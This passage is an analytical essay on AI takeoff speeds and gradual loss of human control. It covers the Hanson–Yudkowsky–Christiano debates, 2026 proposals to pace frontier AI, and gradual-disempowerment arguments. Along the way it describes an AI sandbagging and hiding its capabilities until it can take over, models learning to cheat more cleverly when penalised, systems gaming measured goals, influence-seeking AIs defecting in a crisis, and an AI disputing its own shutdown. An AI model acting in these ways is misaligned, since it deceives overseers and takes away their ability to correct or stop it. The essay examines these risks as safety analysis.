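AI therefore seems to have depended on human culture for the problems, the background theory and, in the Navier–Stokes case, probably the central idea. But it did not have to absorb that culture at a human pace. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa spent years developing their approach, and within days the agents took a similar one further than anyone had before.

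That dependence could still slow AI down if people stopped sharing ideas. Tao warned that even a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort to solve a problem before the original researchers have finished, so mathematicians may keep promising ideas to themselves. In the cultural brain model, a species that relies heavily on copying suffers when it loses access to knowledge. Secretive researchers would cause AI companies a similar problem, though a smaller one if the companies' agents could produce most of the new ideas.

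### Fields with quick answers and fields with slow ones

Mathematics suits this way of working unusually well. A computer can check a proof, a failed attempt uses only computing time, and nobody has to wait for outside evidence. Programming and games share most of these advantages. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the skill doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so models might solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. METR's finding that agents do better on tasks with checkable answers than on research judgement gives that view some support.

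The speed of medical progress depends in large part on how long treatments take to show their effects. If 10,000 AI agents proposed 10,000 drugs in an afternoon, doctors would still have to give the drugs to patients and wait to see who recovered, which might take years. Companies could test many drugs at once and use AI to pick the best candidates, so progress might be much faster than today, but more thinking would not shorten the time an illness takes to return.

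Answers can also be slow to come for social reasons. By the time a school reform shows results, so much else has changed that people disagree about what caused those results. AI could read every study of past reforms in a day, but it would face the same disagreements.

*Limits to Learning* argues that an AI attempting something as unprecedented as taking over the world would have to learn by trying, and that its failures would be conspicuous. It compares the AI to European explorers in the Arctic, who starved where the Inuit lived well because they didn't know how to build igloos or hunt the local animals, and cleverness was a poor substitute for that knowledge. This is a strong argument that an AI couldn't work out a flawless plan entirely in advance. It is weaker for the parts of a takeover that an AI could rehearse in private, such as breaking into copies of widely used software, and less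 reassuring if the early failures look like ordinary crimes or accidents.

AI research falls in between. Agents can quickly check whether code runs faster, and Understanding AI suggests the skill needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may resemble the skill needed to improve models. But a company may still have to wait for a full-scale training run to find out whether a new design works, even if its agents thought of it quickly.

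## Would slow progress give people time to keep control?

AI may improve gradually if it has to wait for training runs, drug trials and other slow evidence. The slow-path argument also depends on people being able to use the extra time to notice and correct errors. Most of the arguments for and against this come from a long dispute about the speed of takeoff.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson over how fast AI would advance. Hanson compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways over many decades, and no single moment divided the industrial world from the one before it. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers began to build humanlike AI, extra computing power and the AI's own help with research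 would soon carry it to superintelligence. That might take from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one started counting.

The two forecasts call for different preparations. Before a sudden takeoff, researchers would have to work out how to make a superintelligence safe without being able to experiment on anything like it. Whoever built it first would also control the whole process. In a gradual takeoff, researchers could test slightly weaker systems, and governments could see that a huge change was under way. But nobody would be in charge, because competition between companies and countries would determine most of what happened.

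Hanson also expected the first humanlike AIs to be human brains copied into computers. Since then, machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, and other people now make the gradualist case.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

The best known of them is Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback. In *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He concludes that somebody will first build AI that falls a little short of general intelligence, and that this weaker AI will already transform the world.

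Christiano turned this into a testable prediction. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and over some eight-year period before it first doubles in two. World output now grows by about 3 per cent a year, so it doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in eight years takes growth of 9 per cent a year, which is close to what China managed in its best decades. Doubling in four years takes 19 per cent a year across the whole world. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, warns in its textbook that a slow takeoff in this sense is by no means slow.

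The word "slow" causes confusion. As AI Impacts notes, Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff would be moderate in Bostrom's terms. A machine that needed something like a human upbringing would develop slowly in Bostrom's sense, but Christiano's arguments give no reason to expect development that slow.

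Christiano relied on the history of technology, in which ships, computers and chess programs mostly improved smoothly. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also reports that large jumps in an established trend seem to be rare. Yudkowsky answered with inventions that had no weaker forerunner. No slightly weaker atomic bomb came first to warn the world, and the Wright brothers didn't succeed by taking a failed aeroplane and making its wings four times as long. Both men knew that people can find a precedent to support almost any conclusion.

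When they debated the question in late 2021, they discussed chimpanzees at length. Chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have about four times as many as chimpanzees, but only the step to humans led to mathematics and spaceships. Yudkowsky suggested that developers might likewise enlarge their models many times with modest results, then do it once more and get something that could take over the world.

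Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so it left easy improvements unused. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. Its sales would leap when it opened one, but hardly any company would go that long without one. AI companies are looking for abilities that would make their products more useful, so they should find the easy gains early. Yudkowsky accepted that aiming for general ability should change the curve of progress, but he saw no reason to be confident about its new shape.

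Christiano seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. He made a similar point about recursive self-improvement, that AI will be mediocre at it before it is great at it. That has been the order at Anthropic, where Claude became a useful assistant to researchers well before it could do their work alone. But Yudkowsky has a good reply about how long the mediocre period lasts. The number of transistors on a chip used to double about every 18 months with human engineers doing the work. If minds a million times as fast did the same work, the doubling time would in theory be under a minute. Factories would never keep up with that, but we could infer very little about the new rate from the old one. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

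### Learning from each generation

CeSIA's textbook uses jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a language model to break its rules, to illustrate how gradual progress helps. People regularly discover jailbreaks, and developers fix them in the next version. Developers could keep doing this in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one a system might become too powerful to modify before the fix was ready, so they would have to find every weakness in advance.

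Koçak and colleagues describe LeCun's version of the argument in their study of podcast guests. LeCun thinks breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He expects a continuing contest between AI and countermeasures, as there has been with every new technology. An AI that tried to manipulate people would have to get past their AI assistants, which would be at least as clever and would work like a spam filter.

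Yampolskiy compares safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Guaranteeing its safety would mean writing the most complex software ever, with no bugs, and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more. People recover from ordinary security failures, but with an existential risk "there is no second chance".

The two men disagree about speed, but Koçak and colleagues trace their dispute to two other questions: whether a large number of well-behaved AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether we can learn anything from the history of countermeasures about failures from which nobody recovers. LeCun's conclusion therefore depends on more than a gradual pace, because years of small, repairable failures help only if people learn from them what they need to know about the large one.

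LeCun's spam filter would also have to be trustworthy. If companies train their attacking and defending models in much the same way, the defenders may have the same faults. His argument about rivals is stronger, at least for now. Amodei said in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. But a lead of a few months matters more as progress speeds up. If AI research ran at ten times its present pace, a company with a three-month lead would be two and a half years ahead at today's rate.

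### People and organisations as the brake

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the delay that matters comes after the laboratory. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society changes. They too use the example of clinical trials, where they attribute the delay to regulation and the risk to patients.

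They treat such a bottleneck as a starting point and ask how to test drugs faster, perhaps partly by computer simulation, without losing the protection that trials give. They see established institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform. In their view, slowing down can give people valuable time, but preserving things as they are shouldn't become a goal in itself. They also want society to prepare many defences besides alignment. They think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

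A year earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had classed AI with electricity and the internet as a "normal" technology. They objected to treating it as a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own. Their newer work relies more on measurement. In a first round of tests, they asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Narayanan and Kapoor see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, which fits METR's findings on research judgement.

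This is a persuasive account of why AI might take a long time to transform hospitals or courts. These brakes offer less protection against a takeover, because many of them slow only uses that need somebody's permission. Yudkowsky made this point to Christiano, saying he thought AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car, since regulators can delay a car for years but a hostile AI wouldn't seek their approval. The agents that attacked outside systems during OpenAI's tests in July 2026 didn't need any organisation to adopt them first. Resilience is the better answer to this threat, because secure computer networks would make an attack harder whoever carried it out, even if every attempt to align the attacker had failed.

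### Why a gradual approach might still fail

However slowly capability grows, some system will be the first that could take control if it tried. Nobody can observe beforehand how it will behave, because no earlier system will have had that ability. Gradualists can reply that if each generation differs only a little from the one before, the last harmless system should be a good guide to the first dangerous one. This holds if behaviour changes as smoothly as ability, but not if a system behaves well only because it has no realistic chance of getting away with anything else. Tarsney's analysis gives some reason to expect power-seeking to appear just when a system gets that chance.

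Steady growth can also produce a sudden change in what a system can do. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose intelligence, scored like a person's IQ, triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper about progress on a benchmark, while its rise from 66 to 200, also in a single year, transforms society.

The success rates of long plans behave in much the same way. An agent that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes a ten-step plan only 11 per cent of the time. If each new generation halves the errors, that rises to 35 per cent, then 60, then 78. Somebody who watched only whether plans succeeded would see a long run of failures and then, after two ordinary improvements, plans that usually work.

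A system might also hide what it can do. Suppose that an AI with an IQ of 200 wants to disempower humanity, expects to need an IQ of 800 to do so, and doubles its score every six months. Its best strategy is to do nothing suspicious for a year and to seem less capable than it is. AI progress would look disappointing from outside until the AI acted. Christiano's prediction about world output would give no warning in that case, because the AI would be holding back the work that would have raised output.

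The AI in that scenario has the difficult task of keeping a secret aim for a year, across many separate runs, while developers retrain and replace it. Today's agents drift and contradict themselves over much shorter periods. Gradual progress should also help, since developers will catch a system that is mediocre at deception before one that is good at it. However, Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Several years of gradual progress could then produce a growing record of apparently good behaviour without making the systems any safer.

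### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto, part of an annual series on AI safety, with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, much as people do now. One person would have as much chance of stopping them as of stopping the American military.

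He admitted that he had no quantitative model behind this and no comparable events to draw on. He thought the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way, and still exceptionally high under realistic policies. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if nobody slows down. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

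He had been a gradualist in 2018, but he was now describing something that his own definition might well count as a fast takeoff. Suppose that superintelligence arrived by the end of 2027 and world output doubled in the following year. For a four-year doubling to come first, it would have had to begin by late 2023, and the world economy has grown by far less than 19 per cent a year since then. Superintelligence could still take years to affect output, in which case the takeoff might count as slow, but people would have learned nothing useful from the definition while they could still act.

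Much of Christiano's evidence comes from mathematics. He said in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) that AI produced more advances in the field in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and that many people took this as an "extremely alarming warning shot". He asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning, which resembles mathematics but is messier and depends more on computing power. Companies are also putting far more money and effort into machine learning. He saw no evidence that progress would slow in the next four years.

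Kapoor and colleagues would object here, since their agents did badly at the kind of messy research that Christiano expects AI to take over. Neither case is conclusive. Their tests measured what agents could do in one round of experiments, and his argument is about how suddenly those abilities can change. Christiano says himself that his estimates are one person's judgement. They deserve attention partly because he had spent years arguing that people would probably see the danger coming.

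He also thinks people may not be able to slow down once they see it. AI companies' security isn't good enough to keep a very powerful model from leaking or being stolen. A company that held such a model back for safety reasons might find that someone else had stolen it, or the methods for building it, and was going ahead. Risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for people to notice in time that things are going wrong. He therefore wants companies to slow down now, while they build the security and rules that would let them slow down later.

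### Slowing down in 2026

The events of 2026 are the best available test of whether warnings make people slow down. In September, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that the July incident had shown how a swarm of agents could get out of hand. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment might take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

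Amodei's reasons for waiting until now support part of the gradualist case. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could say how to use the time. Studying the dangers of advanced AI on that period's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them. He believed that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well.

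The warning did have some effect. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the proposal, and Altman promised to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI, a commitment Anthropic was already making for its own company. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman said pacing had been a major topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

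Governments were much less receptive. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. It would also try out a rule of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed legislation including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for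 every leading company, and called for outside testing and for inspectors with access much like an employee's. He still considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because AI would bring great benefits.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated what these measures would achieve. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the median estimate is that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days. Research continues while the training run waits, so most of the progress happens anyway. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The 14-day rule does more, provided that Anthropic keeps to it throughout takeoff, because it applies again to each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period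 would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence:

| Measure | Lifland: delay to full automation of AI research | Lifland: delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days for Lifland) | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

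The waits gain fairly little time because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. By these estimates, the 14-day rule gains 5 to 10% of the year or two that Amodei hoped for, and a 60-day rule would gain about four months. Both figures depend on the same model of takeoff, so if it is wrong, both are wrong. Lifland stresses how uncertain the estimates are, and assumed that the 60-day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

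Estimates of how many days dangerous capabilities are delayed also leave out some safety benefits. If Anthropic really spends the six weeks making its models harder to steal, it will have fixed part of the problem that Christiano thinks would make slowing down later so difficult.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether it is doing so. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a software blog, points out that only Anthropic knows when it originally meant to start the run, and only it will decide when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic's stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The writer believes that Anthropic postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic had kept releasing products, with new models in September and on 9 November, ten days before its shares began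 trading.

Other critics thought the measures far too small. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He read Amodei's September essay as proposing to slow to 50 and the new one as proposing to slow to 85, but thought the only safe choice was to stop. Even if the dangerous stage were six generations of models away, six 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days.

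Lifland also thinks companies should stop as soon as possible, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the United States leads China by far less than that, he would use a pause to show China that the United States was serious about an international agreement, then try to negotiate one. If negotiations failed, he would have American companies continue as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

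The American lead over China in AI may be more durable than it looks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones so closely. They train on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that American companies have already proved, so a US slowdown would leave them less to copy. Limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it, and longer waits before release might not shrink it at all.

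If that is right, the American companies could delay for several months, as Amodei proposes, and keep their lead without first reaching an agreement with China. But a lead of about a year at most would be much shorter than the many years that Lifland thinks necessary.

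## Could people lose control gradually, without a runaway AI?

Officials, managers and customers could hand over one decision after another to AI systems, each time for a good reason, until they could no longer take the decisions back. This would require neither an intelligence explosion nor an AI that seeks power, so a slow path to general intelligence would not rule it out. Waiting periods give people time to correct systems that behave badly, but they do little about systems that behave well enough for people to keep giving them more to do.

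### Getting what people can measure

Christiano described one way this could happen in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning tries many things and keeps whatever scores best, so it works best on goals that someone can score quickly. You can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but there is no quick way to score whether you helped him work out if she deserves his vote. Christiano expects AI to become much better at persuading Bob than at helping him decide well.

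Suppose a city rewards an AI system for reducing complaints about crime. At first the system sends officers where residents need them. Once it runs out of real improvements, the easiest way to cut complaints further may be to make complaining harder or to hide the police's failures. The city can add another measure, such as a survey of how safe residents feel, but the system may then make them feel safer than they are. Christiano thinks people will manage to fix such problems for a while, but that the systems will eventually become too complicated for people to work out the repairs themselves. They will then use AI for the repairs too, and that AI will also need a measure of success.

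The same thing could happen to shareholders. They might own ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers manipulated them into believing that it was working. Many people really would get richer for a time, so most observers might never agree that something had gone wrong. Christiano expects that a country that slowed down would quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

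There is already some evidence of a gap between what people reward and what is good for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Some users, for instance, repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent its messages word for word. A few users who had sent messages that Claude drafted later said they regretted it.

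Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, so a company that trained its models on those ratings would encourage the problem. Such conversations also became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. The study mostly measured the potential for harm in single conversations, which is weak evidence about lasting dependence.

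The second half of Christiano's account involves AI systems that seek influence. Training could favour them, since doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. They would be useful and look harmless until a war or a cyberattack gave them a chance to stop cooperating. Military leaders might then find that their orders had no effect. That would be a takeover, made easier by earlier dependence on AI. But in the first half, people lose the ability to steer their society even if no system is waiting for a chance to take over.

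### A state that no longer needs its citizens

People keep institutions serving their interests partly by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions that depend on people's labour also have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this influence through labour is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. They expect both kinds of influence to weaken as AI replaces human work and thought. They also expect that where an institution's incentives are already bad for people, AI will follow those incentives more effectively than human staff did.

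People could gradually lose control of a democratic government if it depended less on their taxes. Most governments get much of their money by taxing what people earn and spend, which gives them a reason to pay for schools and hospitals. If AI did most of the work, much of that money would come instead from the companies that owned the AI. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income from oil or another natural resource and has less need to answer to its citizens. But Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, so the outcome isn't certain.

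The government also needs police officers and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. The possibility of refusal limits what any ruler can do, and it disappears if machines do the policing. Protests would then put much less pressure on the government, even if they remained legal.

The law could change last. Politicians would begin by asking AI to draft bills, and later ask it which bills to pass and what the existing law means. Easier drafting would allow longer, more complicated laws that citizens would need AI to understand. Officials might come to regard human judgement as a source of delay and error. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes what it calls a legitimacy paradox. An AI that follows a stated objective looks more impartial than an official with opinions, and people would trust it most on questions too complex for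 anyone to check.

Elections could continue throughout, but whichever party won would depend on the same AI systems for advice, money and enforcement. Losing influence in one area would also make it harder for people to resist losing it in another. If they earned less, for example, they would have less to spend on independent newspapers and universities, which are among the institutions best able to notice that the government had stopped responding to citizens.

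Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people hold a shrinking share of power but may live better than they do today. In the absolute kind, they can no longer secure even what they need. In the most extreme case, the paper compares people to cattle on an industrial farm.

The weakest step in this argument is the claim that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need them. Rich countries already spend heavily on pensioners, whose labour they mostly don't need, because pensioners vote and because everyone else expects to grow old. Votes can therefore protect people who don't work. But pensioners live in countries where other people still collect the taxes and staff the courts, police and army, and nobody knows how well votes would protect a whole population if people no longer did those jobs.

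### Owners who do the power-seeking

*Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) explains how power could pass from people to AI systems that never tried to get it. According to Estep, today's leading models have no final goal. They serve millions of users at once, each with a different aim, and contain goals "as a river contains water". The standard argument from instrumental convergence starts from a system's final goal, so it doesn't apply to them directly.

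The companies that own the models, rather than the models themselves, protect them from attack and theft and try to stop competitors copying them. The companies also raise money for the models, buy them chips and electricity, and make each version more capable than the last. They have commercial reasons to do all this even if the models would not resist being switched off. Estep leaves out one item on the classic list, keeping the system's goals unchanged. This exception is important because people who can still rewrite a system's goals have kept the most important part of their control over it.

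Estep expects AI models to gradually take over the work of protecting and improving themselves. He compares the process to a car with a steering wheel and a self-driving system. The system learns from everything the driver does and takes over more of the driving, until the wheel no longer works. His main evidence is that Claude writes a growing share of the code at Anthropic, where engineers now mostly direct and review the work. He thinks their role may shrink to general supervision.

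Early in a gradual loss of control, if an AI system disputed a decision to shut it down, its owners would just switch it off. Late in it, the system might conclude that it had both the authority and the better judgement, and its owners might not want to switch it off anyway if it was running the power grid.

The account of what companies do is convincing, but whether it applies to AI is much less certain. Claude's share of the code measures how much of it Claude writes, but Anthropic's staff still decide which problems to work on. Estep says that models could absorb companies' habits through training and delegation, but regards the reported cases of models protecting themselves as imitation of human behaviour in their training data. In principle, a company could keep making all the decisions about a model's protection and growth while the model only did its assigned work.

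Estep's remedy could make the problem worse. He wants people to merge with AI, and suggests helping the major AI systems join into one global system so that they don't compete. But that could leave a company or government that distrusts its AI with no rival system to switch to.

### Growing trust on the socialised path

Bringing AI up gradually among people, as Zilberman proposes, doesn't prevent a gradual loss of control, because the plan itself hands authority to the AI. At the highest level of autonomy Zilberman describes, the AI learns all its rules for itself instead of having people dictate them. If people could not take that authority back, they would have lost control by carrying out the plan successfully.

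Besides habit, Zilberman gives three reasons to expect people to worry less as the AI advances: they will have good experiences with it, institutions will adopt it, and regulation will reassure the public. None of these tests whether the AI has learned the right norms, and even weak regulation can reassure people. The people who can delay the AI's actions or suspend its authority would be getting used to it too.

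People are also handing more control to coding agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and give it more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users who reviewed each step approved 97 per cent of its requests. Anthropic suspected that approval had become a habit and made a more autonomous mode the default on most of its plans. It found that this mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, and that business users who adopted it shipped about 25 per cent more code changes.

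Each of these choices is reasonable. If people approve almost everything, their review may add little safety, and asking them wastes their time. Users can also switch the default off, so this is far from a loss of control. But the same reasoning gets stronger as agents become more capable, and it could remove people from one check after another without anyone deciding that people should stop checking.

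### Votes, strikes and ownership

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. Every feedback loop in these scenarios makes matters worse, but in real societies people also push back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. Countries also differ greatly. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Communist Party of China controls how companies use AI, so a worldwide and permanent loss of control seems unlikely.

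This is a good reason to doubt that people would drift passively into powerlessness, but its strength depends largely on timing. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Once AI can do their jobs, a strike costs the employer nothing. Resistance therefore has the best chance while AI still needs a lot of human help. The paper also predicts that people whose incomes depend on AI would form a powerful bloc and defend it against everyone else.

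Early decisions about a technology can last for generations. The British Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks in 1846, which the paper uses to show how a single political choice can fix the course of an industry. Such lasting decisions could help people as well as hurt them. For example, a rule that a human judge must decide criminal cases might survive for a long time if courts built their procedures around it before AI could do the job.

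*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on an internet forum, makes an economic objection. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If they do earn wages, governments can tax them at more than 50 per cent and give people the money. People with money would also decide which books and films succeeded, even if AI made all of them. The writer concludes that a few people are much more likely to gain nearly all the power than everyone is to lose it. If AI systems mostly did as people asked, the writer guesses, everyone losing power would be about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

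If that is right, gradual disempowerment is largely a political problem, and taxes, competition law and elections are the obvious remedies. People without shares might still find rule by a few dozen owners little different from rule by machines. The argument also assumes that owners control their companies, whereas Christiano's deceived shareholders have plenty of capital but don't know what is happening. One reply in the notes is that owners could ask truthful AI assistants for warnings, and this seems to be the main point of disagreement. The notes also give a way this could fail: people might prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, while those who insisted on the truth used AI less and owned a shrinking share of the economy. The thumbs-up ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied are mild evidence for that possibility.

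According to the notes, a handover might not be bad, because people are selfish and often incompetent, and an AI that faithfully served them might govern better. Under Chin and colleagues' definition of control, a government could even gain control by delegating to such an AI, if people could still change the goals.

Finally, the notes suggest leaving the problem until later, because people will understand it better as it develops and will have powerful AI to help. That makes sense if people recognise the problem while they can still act, which Christiano doubts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant expected the loss of human agency to be "highly neglected" over the next five years, and thought those years might offer the only chance to avoid the worst outcomes.

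### When can people take a decision back?

People already depend on pilots, surgeons and engineers whose work they can't judge, without losing control of their societies. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. Until then, people can still overrule an AI system, replace it, or change the institution that uses it.

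*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) lists what people need in order to delegate without giving up responsibility. They must be able to shape the system's goals, object to its decisions, have mistakes corrected, and fall back on another way of doing the work. That fallback requires skilled people, so a hospital that adopts AI has to maintain its doctors' abilities as carefully as its equipment.

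Not every lost skill matters. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still go where they want using satellite navigation. The loss would matter if the satellites failed and nobody on board could find the way home. Society therefore needs some people, but not everyone, to keep the skill.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, recommends keeping a register of every task a team delegates to AI, how much freedom the AI has, and how well it has done. Teams should be able to return tasks to people routinely, without anyone treating it as a failure. Otherwise, pressure to produce more will lead teams to keep giving tasks to AI without taking any back.

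Christiano described the point of no return on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021). He imagined handing work over to 100 billion AI employees. People would then have no other way to do the work, and the AI employees could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. Either problem alone might make the handover permanent, and the first could arise long before the second.

The following signs would help to tell the two situations apart:

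| What to check | People can probably take the work back | People may not be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Reviewers catch most of the serious mistakes | Reviewers approve nearly everything, mistakes included |
| Fallback | Staff can keep the service running without AI | The service stops, or nobody left knows how to run it |
| Past reversals | Managers have reduced AI's authority before | AI's authority has only ever grown |
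| Suppliers | Another company's AI could take over within weeks | Only one system can do the job |
| Those in charge | They would keep their income and position without the AI | They depend on the AI for both |

By these signs, delegation to AI has gone furthest in software in 2026. The 97 per cent approval rate is a warning, but it doesn't prove that review has failed, because most of the requests were probably safe. A company could test its reviewers by adding known mistakes to the queue and counting how many they approve, which is one of the error rates that *HAIF* recommends recording. The programmers who refused to work without AI for METR's research strongly preferred using it and may have depended on it, though they could still write code.

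Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run suggests that companies can still choose to delay AI development. But Claude kept helping with research in the meantime, so the delay didn't show whether Anthropic could manage without it.

For governments, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy and the complexity of legislation. The share of tax revenue that comes from human work would also be useful, since it would show whether a government still had a financial reason to keep its citizens productive. These numbers would change slowly and leave plenty of room for argument. It would be much harder to dispute a case in which a government tried, with voters' support, to take a power back from an AI system and failed.
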